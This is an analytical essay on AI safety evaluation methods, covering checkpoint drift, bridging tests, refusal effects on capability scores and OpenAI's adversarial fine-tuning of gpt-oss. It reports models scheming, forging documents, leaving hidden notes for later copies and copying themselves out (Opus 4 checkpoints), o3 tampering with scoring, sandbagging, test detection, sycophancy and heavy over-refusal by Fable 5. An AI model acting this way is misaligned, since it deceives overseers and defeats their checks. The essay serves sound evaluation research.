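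For biology, OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking-pro itself rather than relying on the proxy argument, because parallel computation can raise some scores and the model was already near the High threshold. The results would have affected the safeguards only if they had suggested the next level, Critical, since OpenAI had decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry with or without parallel computation.

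The pro setting could have mattered more in cybersecurity, where OpenAI judged the GPT-5 models to be below High. OpenAI published results from the cyber ranges (simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish) for gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini, but not for gpt-5-thinking-pro. These results still offer some reassurance, because gpt-5-thinking without hints failed all 30 attempts at each of the five scenarios. Parallel computation could succeed where 30 separate attempts failed if the lines of reasoning can build on each other.

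The same tests show how much a result can depend on the number of attempts. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, failed one scenario in all 16 attempts when OpenAI first tested it, and later succeeded once in 30. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so the two results are compatible. The usual estimate of pass@12, OpenAI's main measure for these tests, is 40% (12/30) after one success in 30 attempts and 0% after none. A single lucky attempt can therefore put two identical versions 40 percentage points apart.

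A smaller model can also outperform a larger related one, so the larger model's results don't necessarily set an upper limit for the smaller one. On the cyber ranges, gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking. Without hints the gap was small: the mini model solved one scenario in 2 of 30 attempts and the larger model in none, a difference that chance alone would produce about half the time. With hints, the mini model solved that scenario consistently and became the first to solve a harder one. OpenAI said the likely reason was that gpt-5-thinking typically had shorter runs on these tasks.

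### o3-pro and the missing card

OpenAI had also used parallel computation in an earlier product, o3-pro, which it released in June 2025 without a separate system card, although the model outperformed previous ones on maths, science and coding benchmarks (Johnivan, 2025, *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its 'Most Intelligent Model'*). Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, objected that the term "system card" exists precisely because the model "isn't the only thing that matters". He accepted that OpenAI might have had good reasons to skip a full assessment, such as scores that had barely changed or other launches that were close, but argued that it should then have said so.

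Brundage's objection is mainly about disclosure. If OpenAI ran a few tests on o3-pro and found no important change, it could have answered him with a paragraph reporting the scores. If it ran none, it could at least have explained why, so that readers could judge its reasons. Without either statement, nobody outside the company could tell which had happened.

The complaint came up again after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art) estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro was the best available model for at least some sensitive biology tasks for about two months, until Claude Opus 4.6 appeared. Outsiders can't confirm the claim in the title, because OpenAI may have run tests that it did not publish.

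### Two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4

The worry with o1 was that the released model might be more dangerous than the tested one, but the tested checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 looked worse than the model Anthropic meant to release. At Anthropic's request, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined an early checkpoint for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users.

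Apollo reported more strategic deception from this checkpoint than from any other advanced model it had studied. In some tests the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo did not think the model could cause a catastrophe this way, and found it less capable of sabotaging other AI models than two earlier Claude models were. Apollo still advised Anthropic against deploying the checkpoint, even inside the company.

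Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely" to a fault in the early checkpoint, which followed harmful instructions far too readily when they came in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal no matter what. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts out of training. It did not think this was the sole cause, and it had to change its training in several ways to reduce the problem.

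Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 without results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios of its own, it expected the final model to behave roughly like other models already in use.

Apollo Research also tested the released model and published the comparison a month later in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), which pools results from seven tasks. When Apollo gave the models a goal without stressing it, or no goal at all, the released model schemed about half as often as the early checkpoint. The confidence intervals did not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When Apollo told the models that nothing except their goal mattered, the released model schemed less on four tasks and more on three, and the overall rate did not change significantly.

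Anthropic's expectation therefore held only in part. Scheming had become less frequent in the setting closer to ordinary use, but it was still more frequent than in any Claude Sonnet model Apollo had tested. The results with the strongly worded goals also raise doubt about Anthropic's explanation. If excessive obedience to system prompts had caused most of the scheming, fixing it should have helped most when the prompts were most strongly worded, but Apollo found no clear improvement in those cases. This may be because the fix targeted prompts that openly asked for harm, whereas Apollo's goals were often harmless in themselves, such as promoting renewable energy.

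Apollo Research remained unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the checkpoint or what safeguards Anthropic planned to use. It wrote that a better recommendation would have been to investigate the cause and do more safety training before any deployment, which is close to what Anthropic did.

### Why propensity results carry over less well

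If a checkpoint completes a difficult task, later versions of the model usually can too. Further training can weaken a skill, but developers rarely want that, and an attacker may be able to recover the lost skill. An early success is therefore fairly good evidence that the released model can do the task.

Propensities are easier to change in either direction, and post-training is partly meant to change them. Early checkpoints of Opus 4 almost always complied when a system prompt asked them to help sell sham medical products, but Anthropic found that the final model's rate had returned to the much lower level of earlier Claude models. Opus 4 also generally continued copying itself out of Anthropic's servers once it believed it had already begun. That behaviour was still largely present at release because ordinary training had barely discouraged it and Anthropic added targeted measures only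 very late. To predict whether a propensity will carry over to the released model, an evaluator would need to know what the training in between rewarded and penalised, which outside testers often do not know.

Propensities also vary with the situation. METR caught early checkpoints of o3 cheating in about 1% of all attempts, but successfully tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at one programming task. The average rate on one set of tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another, even with the same weights.

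Results about capability and results about inclination can be hard to separate. Apollo designed its scheming tests to measure capability, and expected a strongly worded goal to override a model's own inclinations. It later concluded that the tests measure a mixture of both. A model that schemes in 70% of attempts isn't necessarily better at scheming than one that schemes in 30%, because the second may be less inclined to scheme. A nonzero rate does show that the model can recognise scheming as a useful strategy. One would expect that finding about the early Opus 4 checkpoint to carry over to the released model, but not the exact rate. METR's scores also mix capability and inclination, because METR counts successful cheating as failure. A later checkpoint that cheated less could therefore get a higher capability score without having gained any skill.

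A lower rate of bad behaviour in a later version can also mean that the model has become better at detecting tests. In one of Apollo's scenarios, many advanced models checked file sizes, and some recognised that a supposed model file was too small to be real, so Apollo had to make the files and dates more convincing. Apollo found that models wrote that they were being tested and acted on that belief in fewer than 1% of cases, but a model could detect a test without writing that down.

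Outside testers still often work on versions that are not quite final. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a page that summarises its work for developers, lists tests of near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in March. It calls the GPT-5.3-Codex checkpoint "representative" of the model. That checkpoint scored almost perfectly on tests of sabotaging AI research, and the released model very probably shared this capability. Apollo found low rates of deception in the GPT-5.4 checkpoint, but applying them to the released model would require more evidence.

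### Bridging tests

A developer can provide evidence that a tested version can stand for the released one with a bridging test, a quick test run on both. If the two do about equally well, the developer has a reason to apply to the released version the result of a slower test that it ran only on the tested one.

The evaluator has to decide how large a difference would matter before seeing the scores, because afterwards it would be easy to choose a limit that the model passes. Suppose the tested version was 12 points below the rule-out cutoff on an expensive test, and past results suggest that scores on the expensive and cheap tests rise and fall together. The evaluator might then want to rule out a 10-point gain on the cheap test between the tested version and the released one.

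Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss even large differences. Suppose the earlier version answers 60% of 200 questions correctly and the released version answers 63% of 200 other questions, with all answers independent. The 3-point difference has a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.63 × 0.37/200), or about 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −6.5 to +12.5 points. The difference is not significant, but the released version could still be 10 points better. Ruling out a 10-point gain with these scores would take about 370 questions per version.

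Giving both versions the same questions usually helps more than adding questions. Some questions are easy for both versions and some are too hard for both, and these cancel out in the comparison. What matters is the number of questions on which the versions disagree. If the released version gains g questions and loses l out of n, the standard error of the difference is √(g + l − (g − l)²/n)/n. A gain of 6 questions in 200 can come about in different ways:

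| Design | 95% interval for the gain | Does it exclude 10 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 different questions for each version | −6.5 to +12.5 | No |
| Same 200 questions, 28 gained and 22 lost | −3.9 to +9.9 | Only just |
| Same 200 questions, 14 gained and 8 lost | −1.6 to +7.6 | Yes |

Similar versions tend to disagree on few questions, so pairing helps most when a developer has the strongest case that the versions are similar. If their answers were unrelated, the versions would disagree on about 95 of the 200 questions and pairing would not help.

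Published confidence intervals may be too narrow for this purpose. OpenAI calculates its intervals by resampling a model's attempts at a fixed set of problems. It warns that this leaves out much of the variation between problems and can understate the uncertainty in small tests, particularly when a model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. A bridging test with 15 problems and many attempts at each could compare versions precisely on those problems but provide little evidence about the wider skill.

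The bridging test also has to be sensitive to the changes the developer made. OpenAI says recent models get close to perfect scores on its older set of disallowed requests, so two versions could both pass it and still differ on harder requests. If late training improved instruction-following, as with o1, the bridging test should include agentic tasks, because multiple-choice questions could miss the improvement. Both versions should get the same tools, prompts and number of attempts, unless the released version needs different ones to perform at its best. Different checkpoints can lead in different domains, so a biology test can't show that a cybersecurity result applies to the released version.

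For propensities, repeating the original test on the released version is often simpler. Many of these tests are automated, and Apollo's published scheming rates for o3 and o4-mini are based on at least 100 attempts per model and test. If the released version shows no deception in 100 attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3% in that scenario. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts with no deception.

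A bridging test saves the most time and money for trials with human participants, which are slow and expensive to repeat. Anthropic's uplift trial with an early checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4 is an example. If the bridging test can't rule out the gain that the evaluator chose, the developer can add questions, repeat the expensive test on the released version, or apply the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that they are needed.

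### Updates after release

The same problem arises whenever a developer updates a model already in use, because one product name can refer to more than one set of weights. When OpenAI compares a new model with older ones, it uses the latest versions of the older models and notes that their scores may differ from those it published at launch. It also warns that the production model's scores can change with system updates and system prompts.

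In 2025, OpenAI had to roll back one such update, a newly deployed version of GPT-4o that had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users and flatter them. It also changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. Sycophancy is a propensity, and an update can change it without altering the scores on dangerous-capability tests. After release, a developer can also check propensities in real use. In OpenAI's test on prepared conversations, GPT-5's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. Early measurements on real traffic showed drops of 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

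Small updates can add up. If a developer compares each version only with the one before and accepts any gain below 5 points, five updates of 2 points each will all pass, although the model has improved by 10 points in total. Developers should compare each update with the last version that went through the full set of tests. Changes outside the weights also matter. In ChatGPT, a router decides which GPT-5 model answers a question, and OpenAI keeps training that router on data from users, so the deployed system can change while every model in it stays the same.

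Developers can also prepare for updates by applying stronger safeguards early. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking had reached the High threshold in biology, but treated it as High, mainly to prepare for later updates that might be more capable. If an update moved the model across that threshold, the safeguards would already be in place, and OpenAI would need the similarity argument only to show that the new version was still below Critical.

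## Helpful-only and safety-trained versions

Developers sometimes test a version they have deliberately made different from the released one. Many tests of dangerous capabilities consist of harmful requests, so the released version may decline the tasks the evaluator most needs it to attempt. A helpful-only version will attempt more of these tasks but may perform worse on them.

### How refusals lower a capability score

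Let c be the share of tasks a model would solve if it attempted all of them, and r the share it refuses. If the evaluator counts every refusal as a failure, the measured score s is

s = c(1 − r)

A model that could solve 60% of the tasks but refuses 30% of them scores 0.60 × 0.70, or 42%. With a rule-out cutoff of 50%, the evaluator would conclude that the model is below the capability threshold, although its score without refusals would be 10 points above the cutoff. A refusal rate of 17% would be enough to bring the score below 50%.

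An evaluator can recover a model's capability by dividing its score by the share of tasks it attempted (42% / 0.70 = 60%). This works only if refusals are unrelated to difficulty, so that the model would have solved the refused tasks as often as the others. The model must also either refuse a task outright or give it full effort.

The condition about difficulty is the easier one to doubt. Models probably refuse the most alarming requests most often, and these can be easy textbook questions about a notorious pathogen or hard questions about laboratory work. Without that condition, the capability in the example could be anywhere from 42%, if the model would have failed every task it refused, to 72%, if it would have solved them all. An evaluator who knows only the score and the refusal rate can't rule out a capability above 50%.

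How much refusals lower a score also depends on the design of the test. If a model refuses at random 30% of the time, it will refuse the same task five times in a row only 0.24% of the time, so pass@5 barely drops. If it refuses the same tasks every time, extra attempts don't help. In long agentic tasks, even a small refusal rate at each step can end many attempts early. A model with a 3% chance of refusing at each of ten steps will stop before finishing in 26% of attempts.

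Refusals disrupted a test of Claude Fable 5, the general-access model Anthropic released in June 2026. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agentic work. The model flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, mid-task. The evaluators therefore compared Fable 5 with other models separately on the tasks it did alone and the tasks Opus 4.8 contributed to.

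Neither comparison measures what Fable 5's weights could do across the whole test. The tasks it did alone are not a random sample, because the flagged tasks included science questions. If it solved half of the tasks it did alone (an invented figure), it could be capable of solving anywhere from 32.5% to 67.5% of the whole test, depending on how many of the flagged tasks it could solve.

### Why a helpful-only version is not an upper bound

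Ideally, a version without safeguards would refuse nothing and be at least about as capable as the released one. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a "pre-mitigation model" roughly this way. If all helpful-only versions met this definition, their scores would show the most the released versions could do with the same tools and prompts.

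Real helpful-only versions can fall short of this. One may come from an earlier checkpoint, lack later training that added skill, or still refuse some tasks. If d is the capability it lacks compared with the released version, and r′ is its refusal rate, its score is (c − d)(1 − r′). With 8 points of lost capability and 3% refusals, the helpful-only version in the example scores (0.60 − 0.08) × 0.97, or about 50%, which is right at the cutoff even though the released version could solve 60% of the tasks.

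The helpful-only version still scores higher here than the safety-trained version, which scores 42%. But if the safety-trained version refused only 5% of the tasks, it would score 57%, which is higher than the helpful-only version's score.

On one of Anthropic's two long virology tasks, the final safety-trained version of Claude Opus 4 did better than the helpful-only versions. Its best score in five attempts was 0.83, just above the rule-in cutoff of 0.80. If Anthropic had relied on a helpful-only version that scored 0.04 lower, the result would have fallen in the range that calls for more testing. The final version may have done better because the task drew few refusals and late training had made it more skilled.

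The way developers make helpful-only versions may also reduce their capability. Bowen and colleagues point out that a developer may train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. In that case, there is no checkpoint from before the safety training, so the developer has to make a helpful-only version specially. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes helpful-only versions as having their harmlessness "trained away". Such training can leave some refusals in place and may damage other skills.

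### What Anthropic learned about its helpful-only versions

For Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version in expert red-teaming, uplift trials and the automated tests for its CB-1 threshold, which covers known weapons. It used the final version in the automated tests for CB-2, a higher threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Those tests rarely provoked refusals. Anthropic says it never directly compared the two versions, but it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

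The size of d is therefore unknown. Anthropic could have estimated it by also running the helpful-only version on the CB-2 tests. Safety-trained versions rarely refuse those tasks, so most of any gap in scores would come from a difference in skill.

Anthropic looked for refusals and sandbagging, as it had with Claude Opus 4.6. Another model graded 1,700 transcripts of the helpful-only version on the CB-1 tests, and a researcher reviewed every transcript that the grader scored above a low threshold. Eight of the reviewed transcripts showed reluctance. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but made a proper attempt. In the other two, it had to design DNA fragments that would get past the checks companies run on orders for synthetic DNA, and it wrote in its reasoning that it would not try too hard to evade those checks.

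Eight transcripts out of 1,700 is less than 0.5%, and refusals at that rate would barely change a score. But the rate could be higher on a single test. If all eight had come from one test with 100 transcripts, it would have been 8% there. The two DNA transcripts also don't fit the formula, because the model neither refused nor clearly gave full effort. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the answers were worse than usual, since fragments that evade screening better tend to be harder to assemble.

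Anthropic thought the effect on its conclusions was probably small. Several of the tests it relied on most were not very harmful in themselves, so a model was unlikely to hold back on them. Anthropic also ran an audit of about 1,450 simulated investigations on each version and found few differences in behaviour. In one of the largest, the helpful-only version would acknowledge that an AI should not help with a request and then help anyway.

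Several of the published biology scores for Mythos 5.1 also came from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. Anthropic's grader checked a sample of 500 of that checkpoint's transcripts for sandbagging and scored none above 1 out of 10. This gives some reassurance about refusals, but it doesn't show whether the checkpoint was as skilled as the final version.

The expert red-teaming gives a reason to doubt that it was. The testers reported numbers that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, figures that turned out to be guesses, and overoptimistic plans that the model revised only when challenged. Anthropic saw some of these faults in Mythos 5.1 too, but wrote that they "may be more pronounced" in the helpful-only version. It also cited poor technical calibration, among other weaknesses, when it concluded that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2. Part of the evidence for that conclusion may therefore come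 from a fault that is milder in the released model. The automated CB-2 tests don't have this problem, because Anthropic ran them on the final version.

A reader could easily miss which version produced which result. Anthropic's summary of the Mythos 5.1 findings attributes all the evaluations to the final checkpoint, but the detailed account a few pages later contradicts this. For its July 2026 card on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had run the automated biology tests on several checkpoints and a helpful-only version and reported the highest score on each test, so it didn't have to decide in advance whether refusals or missing training would lower a score more.

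### The case for testing before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report results both without safeguards, to estimate what someone could do with unrestricted access to the model, and with safeguards, to estimate what someone could do through the product. The results with safeguards give only a lower limit on the possible harm, since attackers keep finding new jailbreaks.

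Combining the two results gives four cases:

| Dangerous without safeguards? | Refuses reliably with safeguards? | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Probably safe to offer as a service, and even to publish the weights |
| No | No | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before it releases a stronger model |
| Yes | Yes | May be safe as a service, if the developer keeps the weights secret and protects them from theft |
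| Yes | No | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

A developer who tests only a helpful-only version can't tell the first two cases apart, or the last two. If the developer tests only the safety-trained version, they can't tell whether a model that refuses is harmless or dangerous, and only a harmless one would be safe to publish as open weights.

Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions worded so mildly that the models almost never refused. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on capability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the 39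 requests, and the other three models with 10–15%.

If a score above 60% counts as dangerous, GPT-4o is dangerous and refuses too rarely, o1 is dangerous but refuses reliably, and the other two models are in the safest group. With the same results but a limit of 80%, none of the four is dangerous, and GPT-4o's weak refusals matter mainly for its successors.

The paper presents these numbers as an illustration, and they can't support much more. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from guiding someone through the production of a weapon. With 400 questions, the 95% margin of error on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 55% is about 5 points, so the upper end of the range is roughly at the 60% limit. The paper suggests that the two models in the safest group might be safe even as open-weight releases. Justifying such a release would require much stronger evidence, including tests of what an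 attacker could achieve by fine-tuning the weights.

The paper also surveyed what developers had published by early 2025. Only OpenAI had published detailed results from both before and after adding safeguards, for its o1 model. Anthropic reported tests of a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused, and published no comparable results with safeguards. Google tested only the safety-trained version of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities, even though customers could fine-tune the model through Google's cloud service with no restrictions on the training data.

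Bowen and colleagues found that the developers of open-weight models disclosed less. Meta described its CBRN tests of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence that did not make clear which version it had tested. In its cybersecurity tests "without guardrails", the model still refused some requests. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba published only a brief one for Qwen-2. Outside evaluators such as METR and AISI had mostly tested safety-trained versions, perhaps because they could not get access to other versions.

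The survey is now partly out of date. Anthropic's 2026 system cards include tests of its classifiers, and Anthropic says it gives outside evaluators model versions with safety training, without it, or both.

"After safeguards" can also mean either trained refusals alone or trained refusals plus classifiers. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests in a test without its product safeguards, so the figure covers trained refusals but not classifiers. A helpful-only version would presumably refuse far fewer of these requests, and the complete product might block more. Developers who use both kinds of safeguard therefore need at least three results: one with neither, one with trained refusals only, and one for the complete product.

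### Whether only the deployed system creates risk

One counterargument is that risk comes only from systems people can use. For example, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, though Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated targets. No customer can use that version, so its score seems not to reflect the risk from any available product. If the deployed model reliably refuses harmful requests, its users won't get that help, even if the model's weights are capable of providing it.

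Bowen and colleagues discuss a related view based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use in a given setting. On this view, a developer can stop testing once it has one convincing argument, either that the model lacks dangerous capabilities or that it reliably refuses to use them.

A deployed system's refusals limit what an ordinary user can get from the model, but they don't protect against every way people can reach its capabilities.

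- Jailbreaks get past the safeguards from outside. If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The developer can close the attacker's account in the meantime, and one answer is far from a working weapon. Anthropic also found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1 before release, so this route may be hard for some products.
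- Stolen weights come without classifiers. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state attacker, if determined, "could have a significant chance" of getting at Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards. It did not think such attackers were making this a priority.
- Insiders may have access to the weights or to a helpful-only version, so they don't need to defeat the public product at all.
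- Privileged customers get a system with fewer restrictions. Some can also fine-tune a model through the developer's own service, and Bowen and colleagues cite research in which such fine-tuning restored unsafe behaviour despite the service's checks.

The risk that someone steals the weights is the best reason to test a helpful-only version. The developer may decide that theft is unlikely, but it needs to know how much damage a theft could cause before deciding how much to spend on security.

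The safety-case view's argument from missing capability is therefore stronger than its argument from refusals. If a model lacks a dangerous capability even with good elicitation and no refusals, that protects against all these routes, unless an attacker can add the missing skill by fine-tuning. A dangerous model's refusals, even if reliable, protect only against people who go through the product. A developer could reasonably release a harmless model without testing its refusals in depth, but shouldn't release a refusing model without testing its capability. Bowen and colleagues would still test a harmless model's refusals, because the results show whether the safeguards are ready for a more capable successor.

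They also acknowledge that a helpful-only version made for testing is worth stealing, and they recommend strict security and limited access for it. The added danger is smaller if a thief who took the safety-trained weights could easily remove the refusals. It is greater with insiders, who might have access to a finished helpful-only version but lack the skill to make one.

### Fable and Mythos

It is hard to speak of "the model's risk" when two products share the same weights, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits, which turn a software flaw into a working attack. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect such work and pass it to Opus 4.8. Reporting only the Fable 5 score would describe the public product accurately but would badly mislead readers about what the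 weights can do.

In biology, Anthropic reached one conclusion about capability but chose different safeguards for the two products. Its strongest piece of evidence on CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless purpose, protecting crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI models. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours, and the graders estimated that plans like these would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

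Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than it had been for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It therefore gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research, and planned to let vetted users do that research with Mythos 5.

For the 5.1 pair, the version worth testing depends on who might misuse the model:

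| Person | What they can use | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Fable 5.1 with all its classifiers, plus the older models that answer some blocked requests | The complete product |
| Vetted customer | Mythos 5.1 with some classifiers relaxed | The final weights with the classifiers that this customer still faces |
| Thief with the weights | The final weights without classifiers, and with refusals the thief can try to remove | A helpful-only or adversarially fine-tuned version, as well as the final one |
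| Employee with access to test versions | Helpful-only checkpoints | Those checkpoints |

Even the name "Mythos 5.1" covers more than one set of permissions. Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards through one programme for verified users and planned to relax the cybersecurity safeguards through another, so a biologist and a security researcher could have access to different capabilities.

The public product also varies with how it is accessed. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic's main programming interface returned a refusal by default, although developers could choose to have another model answer. If the classifier blocked an evaluator's biology questions, the evaluator would be measuring Opus 4.8 in the apps but recording zeros for refusals through the programming interface's default setting.

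Safeguards that reduce misuse can also make an AI product's behaviour slightly worse. Anthropic ran its behavioural audit on the complete Fable 5.1 product, with its classifiers on and older models answering the requests that the classifiers blocked. The product did slightly worse on several measures of misaligned behaviour because some of the older models were less well aligned, though these models were also less capable of giving dangerous help.

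A low risk rating for the public product may depend mainly on its classifiers. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, argues that Mythos 5.1 would be extremely helpful to someone developing a biological weapon, though it would still make mistakes. According to the commentary, the main protections are the classifiers and the fact that very few people want to make or use deadly pathogens. If this is right, the risk would rise considerably if the classifiers failed, even though the weights and every score from the helpful-only version would not change.

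## Versions fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can modify the model in any way, use it without oversight and make copies that the developer can't take back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems in making such open-weight models safe.

Anyone can modify an open-weight model, so its developer has to test more than the released version. An attacker can train the model to stop refusing, which produces something like a helpful-only version. The attacker can also train it on a dangerous subject, adding skill that none of the developer's versions had. Testing a helpful-only version covers the first kind of training but not the second. To estimate the effect of the second, the developer has to train the model as an attacker would, producing an adversarially fine-tuned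 version.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category OpenAI tracks, because the model was far below the High threshold there and a little more training seemed unlikely to close the gap. They used a near-final checkpoint that they judged similar in capability to the released model.

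The training used RL and had two parts. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, while its scores on general science questions held up. The second aimed to improve its skills in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with planted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text.

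They used four biology tests. One asks multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely appears in print. Another asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA asks what went wrong in a published laboratory protocol, and TroubleshootingBench does the same with unpublished protocols from scientists' own work. The scores, in percent, were:

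| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, safety-trained | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, helpful-only | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, helpful-only with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss, adversarially fine-tuned | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, helpful-only with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
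| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |

Removing refusals made by far the largest difference, but only on the long-form questions, where the score rose from 0 to 62.5. Human experts score roughly 20 on that test. The other three tests ask harmless questions that the model seldom refused, so those scores changed little. The 4-point drop on ProtocolQA is well within the noise for a test with 108 questions.

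Browsing added 8.4 points on tacit knowledge and 0.9 to 4.4 on the other tests. The specialist biology training added 0.3 to 4.6. A developer that tested only a helpful-only version with browsing would therefore have measured scores within 5 points of the adversarially fine-tuned version's on every test. The biology training was the most laborious step and made the least difference here, though it might matter more for a model that had received less training before release.

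The fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on tacit knowledge and the long-form questions, and clearly lower on the two troubleshooting tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

The training did little to improve cybersecurity performance. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the fine-tuned version scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level challenges. Its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

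Wallace and colleagues give several reasons. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing hardly helped, because the fine-tuned model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time and found something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and dropping a promising approach too early. The model had already had extensive training in such tasks, and training on 264 more security puzzles did not fix these weaknesses.

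The researchers also tried other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores, such as training on successful solutions from another model and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than 4 percentage points. To estimate what an attacker could gain by simply trying again, they fitted this curve to the professional-level results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt. α is 1 if repeated attempts are independent, and lower the more they tend to fail for the same reasons. As a hypothetical example, if p were 10%, 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. If α were 0.5, the 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones, and the chance of at least one success would be 65%.

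The fitted curve suggests that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain even after this training. For biology, High means a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI then released the weights. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues describe the net new harm from the release as limited.

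### What METR could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before publishing the study. METR wrote in October 2025 that it had seen an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already fine-tuned in the same way. METR therefore judged the method mainly by its results on a different model.

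METR's review was also limited in other ways. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days using data it could obtain. METR didn't assess gpt-oss as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR states that this didn't change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

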